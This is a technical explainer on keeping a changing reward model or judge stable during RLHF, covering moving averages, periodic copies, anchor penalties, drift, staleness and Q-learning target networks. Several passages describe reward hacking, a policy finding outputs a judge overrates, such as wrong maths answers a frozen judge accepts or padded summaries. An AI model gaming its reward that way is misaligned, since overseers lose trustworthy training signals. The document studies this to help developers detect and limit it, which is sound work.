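# Slow-moving judges: averaging and regularizing a reward model that changes during training

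## Judges that are retrained while they train another model

Many language models learn from a second model's scores. The model being trained is the policy, and the model that scores its outputs is the judge. A judge may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a verifier (a network trained to check answers) or an ordinary language model prompted to grade outputs. Developers often retrain the judge while the policy is still learning from it, so the standard for the policy's outputs keeps changing. Several methods slow this change by averaging the judge's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) over time, replacing them only at intervals, or penalising movement away from their earlier values.

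### How a policy learns from a judge

Take a model that writes summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described a procedure in three steps that developers can repeat. People read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and pick the better one. A reward model, which starts as a copy of a summary-writing model with a new output layer that produces a single number, then learns to predict those picks. Write r(x, y) for its score for summary y of post x, y⁺ for the summary that the person preferred and y⁻ for the other. The loss that training reduces is

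−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference between scores into a probability. Suppose the post asks for advice about a first date at the beach. The reward model gives 1.2 to a summary that mentions both the date and the beach, and 0.3 to one that omits the beach. The difference of 0.9 amounts to a prediction that a person would prefer the fuller summary with probability 0.71.

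In the last step the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtract a charge for moving away from the policy's starting point. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − c · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting policy, and c sets the size of the charge. Its purposes are to keep the policy's outputs varied and to keep them close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. The charge restrains the policy and does nothing to the judge. Some methods for slowing a judge use very similar formulas, so it is easy to confuse the two.

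### Why developers update the judge

The reward model learned from summaries that early models wrote. As training goes on, the policy writes different ones, and the judge has to score outputs unlike any it has seen. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this precisely. Let w° be the judge weights that best predict human preferences on the first policy's outputs, and w\* the weights that do best on the current policy's outputs. If L is the judge's average loss on the current policy's outputs, then

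L(w°) ≥ L(w\*)

because w\* is by definition the minimiser. The two sides are typically equal only at the start, before the policy has moved. More labels on the first policy's outputs don't help, since they only bring the judge closer to w°. The argument does assume that the judge can't represent human preferences exactly. A judge that could match them everywhere would have the same best weights for every policy.

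Meta collected human preferences for *Llama 2* (2023), its family of open models, in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered fresh comparisons from the latest chat model, reasoning that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a related reason. Its judges had few examples of very good outputs to learn from, and the best current policy could supply more. Each round mixed new comparisons with old ones and trained a new judge on the mixture instead of continuing to train the old one. Meta still works in similar rounds for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. In each cycle, the developers deploy a model, collect conversations and annotators' preferences,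 train reward models on them and then train the next chat model.

The rounds can be much shorter. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, define three schedules. In the offline schedule, the developers train the judge once, on comparisons between the initial policy's outputs, and then leave it fixed. In the periodic schedule, they refit it after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons. In the online schedule, they adjust the judge slightly after every batch, and then adjust the policy. *J-Zero* (2026), a system in which one model sets tasks, another solves them and a third judges, updates its judge to suit the latest solver, not to make it a better reward model in general. Ackermann and colleagues would ideally refit the judge after every policy update, but that takes too much computing, so they do it after every k updates. They also avoid collecting new labels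 by giving more weight to old comparisons whose outputs the current policy would be more likely to produce.

### Why updating is risky

An updated judge learns from outputs that the policy chose to produce, so a change in the policy can change the reward even when the standard has stayed put. The clearest illustration comes from Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They train a policy to imitate a stronger teacher model whose text they can read but whose probabilities they can't. The judge learns to score the teacher's responses above the policy's, and the policy trains on that score. With unlimited data and a fully flexible judge, the best score is

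r(x, y) = log[ τ(y|x) / π(y|x) ] + a constant for each prompt

where τ is the teacher's distribution over responses. In their example the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the policy does the reverse. The judge then scores A above B by log 16, about 2.77. If the policy improves to an even split, the same formula gives log 4, about 1.39. The teacher is the same and so are the answers, but the advantage of A has halved. Some of this is desirable, because a policy that matches its teacher has nothing left to correct. Forgetting is harder to defend. Ma and colleagues imagine a policy that stops hallucinating and starts refusing to answer. A judge that trains only on the latest outputs now sees refusals and gets little signal about hallucinations, though the policy could easily return to them.

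The labels are another source of trouble. Human comparisons are expensive, so some developers have the judge label its own training data. At each step of the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. The judge scores them, and a second output of the same network predicts the average score for that prompt. Responses that score clearly above the prediction are labeled good, and those clearly below it are labeled bad. The judge trains on these labels and rescores the responses, and the policy learns from the new scores. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy trained for reward will keep producing responses the judge is weak on, which are the ones the judge most needs to learn from. That seems right, but the labels can still be wrong. If the judge badly overrates a response, the response is labeled good, and the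 next update can entrench the mistake.

Correcting such a mistake requires grounding, which is evidence from outside the loop, such as human labels, exact answers or an independent scorer. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a paper on driving and robot policies, therefore distinguishes a judge refreshed on its own labels from one refreshed on true labels. Both count as "updated", but their risks are quite different.

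The judge and policy may also share weights. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) train one small set of added weights to write programs, choose the better of two programs and repair failed ones. A comparison is answered with a single token (a word or piece of a word), whereas a program is long, so training on one task can worsen performance on the other. The reward still comes from running the programs against tests, so judging is only a side task. When the shared weights also supply the reward, every policy update changes the judge, even if nobody meant to retrain it.

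Using separate copies of the model as policy and judge avoids this. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a chemistry model on tasks such as describing a molecule, and reward it according to how probable the original molecule is given the description. The policy and the judge start as copies of one model, and the judge stays fixed for a whole phase of training. The next phase reverses the task and starts with fresh copies of the improved model.

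### Drift, staleness and exploitation

Three different failures can produce the same training curve, on which the judge's scores rise and the outputs get no better.

*Drift* is change in the judge's scoring that lowers its agreement with the intended standard, so a fixed judge cannot drift. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) measures drift as a fall during training in the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. It does this in an artificial world small enough to list every possible output with its true quality.

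*Staleness* is a loss of accuracy that occurs when a judge stays the same but the policy starts producing outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. The judge remains as accurate as before on the old outputs.

*Exploitation* occurs when the policy finds outputs that a given judge scores too highly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studies a simple case in which a frozen language model judges mathematics answers without seeing the correct solution, and the policy learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

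Staleness and exploitation often occur together, because a stale judge overrates some unfamiliar outputs and underrates others, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the ones it overrates. But a judge can also be exploitable from the start, on the kind of outputs it was trained on, as when a reward model overrates long summaries. Drift is easier to isolate, by testing each new version of the judge on a fixed set of outputs with trusted labels. If the judge gets worse on this set, it has drifted, but if it holds steady there and does badly on the policy's newest outputs, it is more likely stale.

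### The update rules

Let wₜ be the weights of the online judge, the copy that developers are updating at step t. Let sₜ be the weights of the copy that computes the reward at that step, so the policy trains on r(x, y; sₜ). When sₜ lags behind wₜ, that second copy is the slow judge. Both copies start from the same weights, w₀.

| Rule | Weights that supply the reward at step t | Setting |
|---|---|---|
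| Update every step | sₜ = wₜ | none |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | sₜ = β sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) wₜ | decay β, just below 1 |
| Periodic copy | sₜ = wₜ if t is a multiple of M, otherwise sₜ = sₜ₋₁ | interval M |
| Permanent freeze | sₜ = w₀ | none |
| Average of separate runs | sₜ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n at every t | number of runs n |
| Anchor penalty | sₜ = wₜ, with wₜ trained to reduce F(w) + λ D(w, a) | strength λ, anchor a |

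With β = 0.99, an EMA moves the slow weights 1% of the way towards the online weights at each step. Setting β to 0 copies the online weights at every step, and setting it to 1 freezes the slow weights permanently. A periodic copy, made every M steps, covers the same range, from M = 1 to an M longer than the run. Between those extremes, an EMA changes the reward slightly at every step, while a periodic copy leaves it fixed for M steps and then changes it all at once.

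Copying the judge less often has a different effect from training it less often. With a periodic copy, the online judge can keep learning between copies, and the policy receives the result later. If developers instead train the judge only at every tenth step, it may also learn only a tenth as much. Researchers who change both in one experiment can't tell which one mattered.

In the anchor penalty, F is the judge's ordinary loss on its current data, a is the weights of an earlier judge, and D measures the distance from that judge. D can be the squared distance between the weights, ‖w − a‖², which takes little compute, but a small change in weights sometimes changes the scores a lot. D can also be the average squared difference between the two judges' scores on a chosen set of outputs. This directly measures changes in the scores, which are what the policy is trained on, but it covers only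 that set. Either way, the penalty slows the online judge itself, so developers can combine it with an EMA or a periodic copy.

Asghari and colleagues apply both an EMA and a penalty to the policy. They average the policy's weights over time and use the penalty to keep its token probabilities close to those of the averaged copy. Their online schedule applies neither method to the judge and immediately uses its newest weights to compute rewards.

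### Averaging over time and averaging over runs

The average of separate runs differs from the other entries in the table because nothing in its formula changes with t. The weights v₁ to vₙ belong to n judges that developers fine-tuned separately, usually before policy training began. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) gives the same formula for models in general, under the usual name of a model soup. Averaging reward models is attractive partly because one averaged judge takes less compute to run during training than several, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) notes. The averaged judge may also be better than any of the judges that went into it, but it is still frozen and can go stale like any other frozen judge.

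An EMA, by contrast, averages successive states of a single run and is updated as the run continues. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) makes this distinction for neural networks in general. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) uses both kinds of averaging, first across checkpoints within each run and then across runs.

Wolf and colleagues also study a rule that falls between the two. After round k of retraining, they average the weights of all k judges so far:

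sₖ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) / k

Each judge starts from the same base model and trains separately, as in a model soup, but each learns from a later policy than the one before, so this is an average over time. Each new judge also changes the average less than the last, because the newest judge's share falls from half in round two to a tenth in round ten. In an EMA, that share is always 1 − β.

### Stability against responsiveness

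Developers slow a judge for stability, so that the same output earns nearly the same reward from one step to the next. This reduces responsiveness, the speed at which a change in the online judge reaches the policy. The delay is harmful when the change is an improvement, for instance after a batch of new human labels, and helpful when the change is drift. A frozen judge can become outdated as the policy changes, while a judge that follows the policy closely can drift. The risk of exploitation doesn't simply rise or fall with the judge's speed, because the policy has more time to find a fixed flaw, but a moving judge may lose that flaw or acquire a new one. The question for each rule is how much stability it adds, how much delay it causes, and which failures remain at any speed.

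Algebra and theorems come first because they show what the rules do for any model that meets the stated assumptions. They include calculations of lag and the theory of target networks. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict future reward, and a target network is a lagging copy of that network that supplies its learning targets. Controlled experiments follow, grouped by design. Some change only the judge's speed, while others test slowly updated teachers, averaged reward models, or anchor penalties, or compare frozen judges with updated ones.

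## Lag, noise and resting points: what the algebra of slow updates shows

An exponential moving average delays lasting changes in the online judge and smooths out brief ones. Simple algebra gives the size of both effects for any single weight. These results apply only approximately to the judge's scores, because a neural network's output isn't proportional to its weights, but the approximation is good when the weights change little.

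### Lag, half-life and noise

The rule is sₜ = β sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) wₜ. Replacing sₜ₋₁ by its own formula, then sₜ₋₂, and so on, gives

sₜ = (1 − β)(wₜ + β wₜ₋₁ + β² wₜ₋₂ + …)

The slow judge is therefore a weighted average of every online judge so far, with each one weighted β times as much as the one after it.

Suppose the online weight rises by u at every step, and let dₜ = wₜ − sₜ be the gap between the two copies. Each step adds u to the gap, and the EMA then closes a fraction 1 − β of the total, leaving

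dₜ = β(dₜ₋₁ + u)

If the online judge moves a distance u per step, the gap d between it and the slow judge stops growing when d = β(d + u), so it settles at u × β/(1 − β). The online judge covers that distance in β/(1 − β) steps, so the slow judge trails by that many steps. A faster-moving online judge widens the gap but doesn't change the lag in steps.

The lag is also the average age of the online judges in the mix, if the newest has age 0. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, gets 1/(1 − β), one step more, because he counts the newest observation as one period old.

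If the online judge jumps to a new value and stays there, each step leaves a fraction β of the gap between it and the averaged judge. After k steps, a fraction βᵏ of the original gap remains, so the gap's half-life is ln 2/(−ln β) steps.

For noise, suppose that the online weight jitters around a fixed value, with independent errors of variance V at each step. The variance of a weighted sum of independent errors is V times the sum of the squared coefficients:

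V(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = V(1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = V(1 − β)/(1 + β)

| Decay β | Steady lag, in steps | Half-life, in steps | Share of independent noise variance left | Periodic copy with the same mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.3% | every 19 steps |
| 0.96 | 24 | 17.0 | 2.0% | every 49 steps |
| 0.99 | 99 | 69.0 | 0.50% | every 199 steps |
| 0.999 | 999 | 692.8 | 0.05% | every 1,999 steps |

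If L is the lag, the share of variance left is 1/(2L + 1), so halving the variance requires about twice the lag. An equal-weight average of the latest online judges has the same tradeoff. *Forecasting Theory*, a University of Texas teaching page, shows that when the window is chosen to leave as much noise as a given EMA, the two also have the same lag.

The exact decay may not matter much. Nau forecasts a noisy series of 99 observations whose average level moves slowly up and down. Without smoothing, the typical forecast error is 122. It falls to 101, 98 and 100 with β = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, then rises to 106 with β = 0.9, where the forecasts trail too far behind the turning points. The best decay for a judge would depend on how quickly its useful changes arrive compared with its noise, but it's plausible that its error would also stay near the minimum over a wide range of decays.

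### The same mean age, a different reward

With a copy every M steps, the slow judge's age rises from 0 to M − 1 and then resets, so its mean age is (M − 1)/2. Copying every 50 steps gives a mean age of 24.5, almost the same as the 24 steps of an EMA with β = 0.96. Experimenters can match the two rules by mean age, as one study of slowly updated teachers did.

The EMA and the periodic copy still affect the policy differently. The EMA passes on 4% of any change in the online judge to the reward immediately, half after 17 steps and 87% after 50. The periodic copy passes on none of the change until the next copying step.

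When a fault appears in the online judge for five steps and then disappears, the EMA takes in at most 18% of it, and the effect then fades. The periodic copy misses such a fault nine times out of ten, but the tenth time, the policy trains against the full fault for 50 steps. Averaged over many such faults, both methods give the same exposure, equal to five steps at full strength. Which is better depends on how the harm grows with the size of the error. If the policy can tolerate a small error but not a large one, the EMA is safer. If even a slight reward for bad behaviour is enough to trigger that behaviour, the periodic copy may be better because it misses most faults.

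The copy also doesn't reduce noise. It keeps the online weights from one moment, including any error in them, for M steps.

### When averaging helps training

The noise column in the table is optimistic, because successive online weights are rarely independent. Each is the last one plus a small adjustment. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work out the effect for a weight that noisy updates keep pulling towards a single best value. If ρ is the correlation between one step's weight and the next, the share of variance left is

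[(1 − β)/(1 + β)] × [(1 + βρ)/(1 − βρ)]

With ρ = 0 this is the formula above. With β = 0.99, the EMA leaves 0.5% of the variance when ρ = 0, 8.7% when ρ = 0.9, and half when ρ = 0.99, because averaging does little to reduce errors that last as long as the EMA's memory.

Averaging also can't correct a consistent error. Hu and colleagues construct a loss with its minimum at 0 but a steeper slope on one side, so noisy training with a constant step size hovers around a point above 0. An EMA of the weights varies less but hovers around the same wrong point.

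Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, study the error that lag causes in a similar model with a fixed best setting. Their theory uses an equal-weight average of the whole run. Over a long run, the error of this average approaches the lowest that any unbiased method can achieve, but over a short run the average stays close to the starting point and can do worse than the latest weights. They propose shifting the average in the direction the weights have moved since the start, in proportion to the distance moved. In their tests on language models, the corrected average improved faster than both an ordinary EMA and the unaveraged weights.

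That correction looks less attractive for a judge because it assumes that the best weights stay fixed, and a judge's best weights can change as the policy does. If the weights are drifting rather than improving, the correction makes the drift show up in the judge sooner.

Another problem with an equal-weight average is that its lag keeps growing as judges are added, whereas an EMA's lag levels off. The running average that Wolf and colleagues use has a mean age of (k − 1)/2 rounds after k judges, which is half a round at round two and 4.5 rounds at round ten. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) notes that large learning systems often favour recent weights for the related reason that early training may change too quickly to be worth remembering.

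Steadier weights aren't always better. Hu and colleagues trained an image generator with 675 million parameters and compared ways of reducing how much its weights fluctuated late in training. Plain EMA cut the variability to 0.08% of the unaveraged level. Adding a gradual cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, brought it down to 0.0016%. Over the next 5,000 steps, test loss fell slightly with plain EMA and rose slightly with the steadier method, though the steadier method's loss remained lower. The lowest loss came from a third method, which keeps taking large steps and averages the weights over an ever longer stretch of them.

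### A feedback loop in one number

So far, the slow judge has had no effect on the online judge. In a real loop, the slow judge rewards the policy, the policy's outputs train the online judge, and the online judge updates the slow one. A model with a single number can illustrate the effect of this feedback. Its values are chosen only for easy arithmetic.

Suppose the judge cares about the length of summaries. Let s be the length that the slow judge favours, in words above what readers want, so that the truth is 0. Each step then has three parts:

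1. The policy lands at s + b. Here b is exploitation, the extra padding for which the judge mistakenly gives credit.
2. Developers fit the online judge to a mixture of the policy's outputs and outside evidence, w = (1 − g)(s + b) + g × truth, where g is the share of grounding.
3. The slow judge moves a fraction τ of the way towards w. This is an EMA with τ = 1 − β.

Putting the parts together, with the truth at 0, gives

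change in s = τ[(1 − g)b − g s]

The policy's padding pushes the judge away from the truth, and the grounding pulls it back in proportion to its error.

When b = 1 and there is no grounding (g = 0), the pull disappears and s rises by τ at every step, without limit. A smaller τ slows this drift but doesn't stop it. The judge is off by ten words after 100 steps with τ = 0.1, and after 1,000 steps with τ = 0.01.

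*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a real loop of this kind.

In that 2026 paper, a judge had to infer the grading criteria from each conversation, with no outside rubric, and trained repeatedly on its own earlier outputs. Its critiques looked plausible in every round, but it accepted fewer and fewer outputs until it rejected nearly all of them. The algebra above implies that an EMA would have delayed this result but not prevented it.

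If grounding now supplies a tenth of the evidence (g = 0.1), the judge comes to rest when 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × s, so s = 9. The fraction τ multiplies the whole bracket, so it cancels. In the table, the judge starts at the truth. For the last column, each fit of the online judge also has independent noise with a standard deviation of one word.

| Fraction τ | Half-life of the approach, in steps | Error after 100 steps | Resting point | Typical scatter around it |
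|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 5.7 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 693 | 0.86 | 9 | 0.22 |

Averaging changes how fast the judge's standard moves and how much it scatters, but not where it settles. The speed can still matter a great deal, because the slowest judge is off by less than a word if the run ends after 100 steps. Slower movement also gives developers who check the judge from time to time longer to notice the trend. But the low scatter could mislead them, since the slowest judge eventually gives very consistent scores around a standard that is nine words off.

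Increasing the grounding g lowers the resting point, which is (1 − g)b/g. With b = 1, raising g from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it from 9 to 4, and raising g to 0.5 lowers it to 1.

Research on models that train on their own output gives a close parallel. In *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), a share α of each generation's training data is real, and one part of the bound on the error after i generations grows as

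(1 − (1 − α)ⁱ)/α

With τ = 1, the judge's error after i steps is this same expression, with g in place of α, multiplied by (1 − g)b. For any fixed share α of real data, the expression stays below 1/α. As α approaches zero, the expression approaches i, so the errors add up. The paper concerns generators, not judges, but in both cases a constant supply of outside evidence bounds an error that would otherwise grow without limit.

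The more general theory of models that change the data they later learn from is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A stable model needn't be the best one available, just as the judge that rests at 9 fits its training mixture perfectly and is still wrong. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview, repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. With squared error in the one-number loop, this means that a one-word change in s must move the average training target by less than one word. The target moves by 1 − g words, so any amount of grounding is enough to make the loop converge, though it may converge to a wrong value.

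The timing of updates fits the same pattern. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares releasing a model after every small update with releasing it only after several updates. Under the theory's assumptions, both methods approach the same stable point but at different rates, and waiting works better when the starting model is bad. A periodic copy in the one-number loop also rests at 9.

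Mean age is an imperfect guide to drift speed here. With b = 1, no grounding and an online judge that refits fully at each step, the EMA with β = 0.96 drifts by two words every 50 steps. A judge copied from the online judge every 50 steps drifts by only one, because the online judge learns nothing new until the policy's reward changes. Two rules that lag equally behind a given path can therefore drift at different speeds when they also influence the path.

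### Fixed anchors and moving anchors

To change the destination without more grounding, developers can hold the judge near an earlier version. In the one-number model, this adds a pull −λ(s − s₀) inside the bracket, where s₀ is the anchor and λ the strength of the pull:

change in s = τ[(1 − g)b − g s − λ(s − s₀)]

With b = 1, g = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and an anchor at the truth, the judge rests where 0.9 = 0.6 × s, so the anchor lowers the resting point from 9 words to 1.5. The anchor stops the drift even with no grounding (g = 0), and the judge then rests at b/λ, or 2 words.

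The improvement depends on the anchor being good. Suppose the first judge was off by four words, so s₀ = 4, and the policy exploits nothing, so b = 0. Grounding would gradually remove the judge's error if there were no anchor, but with one the error settles at 0.5 × 4/0.6, or about 3.3. More training doesn't reduce it further, because the pull towards the old judge exactly balances the pull of the evidence.

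Both results follow from one formula. If s\* is where the judge would rest without an anchor, then with one it rests at

(g s\* + λ s₀)/(g + λ)

This is a weighted average of the free resting point and the anchor. With the values above, the anchor gets five sixths of the weight. If both err in the same direction, an anchor reduces the final error when the old judge is closer to the truth than the free loop would end up, and increases it when the old judge is further away. For example, an anchor that is off by four words still helps if the free loop would end up off by nine. The anchor also makes the judge less responsive. If new labels show that readers' preferred length has risen by six words, the free judge eventually moves by six words, but the anchored one moves by only one. With an EMA, the judge would still move by the full six, but later.

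None of this works if the anchor follows the judge. Suppose the penalty measures the distance from the immediately preceding judge, so the pull on each new judge is −λ times its latest change. Then

change = τ[(1 − g)b − g s − λ × change]

and solving for the change gives

change = [τ/(1 + τλ)] × [(1 − g)b − g s]

This is the original loop with a smaller step. The pull disappears when the judge stops moving, so the judge again settles at 9. Without grounding, it drifts forever, but more slowly.

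An anchor that trails further behind gives a similar result, as one can see from Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*. They penalise a policy for departing from an EMA of its own weights, and derive how the gap between the two behaves when the learning signal changes slowly. Let p be the distance that the signal pushes a weight at each step, and κ the fraction of the gap that the penalty removes. Their equations lead to a steady gap of p/(1 − β + κ), after which the weight keeps moving at a speed of

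p × (1 − β)/(1 − β + κ)

With β = 0.99 and κ = 0.09, a constant push moves the reward model at a tenth of the original speed. The model stops moving under that push only if β = 1, which fixes the anchor permanently. When the push disappears, the gap between the model and a moving anchor closes, and the penalty has no further effect.

A strong penalty can itself cause instability. In Zhang and Ba's analysis, the gap settles smoothly when κ is at most β, oscillates as it settles when κ is between β and 1 + β, and grows without limit when κ is above 1 + β. Their calculation is for a policy, but the same linear equations would describe a judge with this kind of anchor. A developer who keeps raising the penalty to steady an unstable judge could eventually make it less stable.

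An anchor that developers replace after each round of training combines the two cases. It is fixed within a round, so it limits how far the judge can move in that round. But the anchor itself changes between rounds, so over many rounds the judge can move any distance in small steps.

### What the one-number model leaves out

The most questionable assumption is that exploitation, b, stays constant. It may depend on the judge's speed, in which case speed would affect the resting point after all. If slowing the judge doubled b from 1 to 2, for example, the resting point in the loop with 10% grounding would rise from 9 to 18. Slowing the judge could also lower b, and algebra can't determine which happens.

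A neural network also has many interacting weights. Averaging the weights of two judges isn't the same as averaging their scores, and if the judges are far apart, the judge with averaged weights can be worse than either. There may be several resting points, and the step size can then influence which one the judge reaches. The convergence theorems are also weaker. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that, unless the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), training can be expected only to reach a region where the remaining slope is small, not an exact stable point.

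The one-number judge gets worse gradually, so there is always a chance to intervene, but real judges can also fail abruptly. A judge that starts giving every output the same score leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. An EMA would spread that collapse over more steps, but the score differences between good and bad outputs would still shrink towards zero unless the online judge recovered.

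Finally, the model assumes that grounding always covers the answers the judge scores wrongly. A policy that stops exploring may produce only one kind of answer, and labels on those answers provide little information about other kinds. The judge could then settle on accurate scores for the answers it sees while badly underrating a better one that the policy no longer tries. Neither an EMA nor an anchor would make the policy try that answer again.

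## Target networks in Q-learning: theorems, ablations and the limits of the comparison

Slow copies of a network became standard in deep Q-learning, a method for training programs to play games and control robots. Researchers have studied them there for over a decade, so there are many more theorems and experiments on them than on slow copies of judges. The basic problem is similar to the one with judges, because in Q-learning a network learns from targets that change whenever the network does.

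### A network that supplies its own targets

Q-learning estimates Q(state, action), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state. The value of the action should then equal the Bellman target:

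r + γ × max Q(new state, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a available in the new state. If the reward is 1 and the best next action has an estimated value of 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. A network that predicted 8 for the first action would adjust its weights to bring the prediction closer to 10.9.

In Q-learning, most of the label is the network's own prediction, so it changes during training, unlike the fixed labels of ordinary supervised learning. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that an update that raises the value of one action often raises the values in the next state too. This raises the target, so the next update raises the first value again. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes the resulting instability to the lack of a fixed objective.

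A method can become unstable when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, a combination researchers call the deadly triad. In function approximation, states share weights, so learning about one changes the predictions for others. Bootstrapping is the use of predictions inside targets. In off-policy learning, the training data come from a different policy from the one whose value the network is estimating. Deep Q-learning has all three and often works anyway. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) suggests looking at how much of each a method contains, since all three are matters of degree.

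### A runaway case

A network with two weights is enough to show both the problem and the remedy. States A and B both lead to state C, and all rewards are 0, so every correct value is 0. The network predicts u for A and v for B, and its discounted prediction for C is 2(u − v). A appears in the training data ten times as often as B, and C never appears, so each step moves u a tenth of the way to its target and v a hundredth of the way.

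A and B have the same target, 2(u − v). If u starts at 1 and v at 0, the target starts at 2. After one step u is 1.1 and v is 0.02, so the target rises to 2.16. After 100 steps u is 339 and v is 83. The target grows with the gap between u and v, and a higher target raises u faster than v.

If we now hold the target at 2, both weights approach 2, and v eventually catches up. The next target is 2(2 − 2) = 0, and both weights fall to the correct value.

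| Target copied from the online weights | Long-run change in the error per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step | × 131 |
| Every 50 steps | × 1.20 |
| Every 100 steps | × 0.86 |
| Every 500 steps | × 0.65 |

The interval between copies has to be long enough for v to catch up. The weights diverge with a copy every 68 steps and converge with a copy every 69. An EMA also works if it is slow enough. The weights diverge with β = 0.98 and converge with β = 0.99.

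The best interval between target updates can be hard to guess. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) varied it in experiments that stored values in a table instead of a network. With short intervals, the agent sometimes failed entirely. With medium ones, it learned quickly but then stopped improving, and with long ones it learned slowly but succeeded.

### Periodic copies and soft updates

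The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. It computes the Bellman targets with a target network that is periodically copied from the online network. DQN also stores past experience and trains on random samples from it, so that successive examples resemble each other less.

*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG, a method for controlling simulated robots and vehicles that replaced the periodic copy with an EMA. DDPG trains a critic, which estimates the value of actions, and an actor, which chooses them. Each network has a slow copy that moves 0.1% of the way towards the online weights at every step, so β = 0.999 and the steady lag is 999 steps. The developers found they needed both copies to train the critic consistently without divergence.

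They also ran a version without target networks, five times on each task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a planning program with full access to the simulation gets 1. Averaging their published results over 26 physical-control tasks gives 0.72 with target networks and 0.22 without. The average score was higher with target networks on every task except a simple reaching task, which both versions solved.

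The best runs differed much less, averaging 1.08 with target networks and 0.86 without over the same tasks, where each best run was the top one of five. Without target networks, the algorithm could often learn a good policy, but not dependably. On the pendulum task, for example, it scored 0.95 in its best run but averaged only 0.10. This fits the view that target networks stabilize training, though five runs per task is a small sample for judging how often training fails.

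### What the theorems establish

*Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) covers predicting the value of a fixed policy, with no choice of best action. The predictions are weighted sums of fixed features, the "linear" case that most of the theory covers. Lee and He proved that, if the step sizes shrink suitably, learning with an EMA target converges to the same solution as learning without one, and so does learning with a pair of networks that supply each other's targets. For periodic copies, their bound on the data needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as (1/ε²) log(1/ε).

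These results show that slow targets do not change the solution that learning converges to. They provide little evidence about whether slow targets can stabilize an unstable learner, because the data come from the same policy that the network is evaluating, and ordinary learning already converges in that setting. In a simulation with ten states, the EMA version started more slowly but ended with lower error and variance. The periodic version sometimes fluctuated badly until Lee and He reduced its step size from one interval to the next.

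In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) studied learning from off-policy data, where ordinary methods can diverge. They noticed that when the target weights move much more slowly than the online weights, training the online network is an ordinary regression problem with nearly fixed labels. They added a penalty on large weights and a limit on how far the target weights could move, and proved that both networks then converge if the features are small enough.

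They then tried Baird's example, a small problem on which Q-learning is known to diverge. The standard methods diverged without a target network, even with a mild penalty on the weights. Adding a target network made learning converge even with no penalty, a case the theorem doesn't cover. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) combined a target network with truncation, which caps the value estimates, and proved that linear Q-learning is then stable, up to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the true values.

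*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives the most direct account of the update rules themselves, without added penalties or caps. It treats periodic copying as a range that runs from updating the target after every step, as in ordinary Q-learning, to updating it only after the learner has fit the current target completely.

The idea is easiest to see with one weight. Let c be the change in the target when the prediction rises by 1, and let h be the fraction of the gap to the target that each step closes. If the target stays fixed for M steps, the error at the next copy is the old error multiplied by

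c + (1 − c)(1 − h)ᴹ

With M = 1 this is 1 − h(1 − c), and as M grows it approaches c. Long intervals therefore work if c is between −1 and 1 and fail otherwise.

With c = 1.8 and h = 0.1, copying at every step multiplies the error by about 2,200 over 100 steps. Copying every 50 steps multiplies it by only 3.2 over the same period, but the error still grows without limit.

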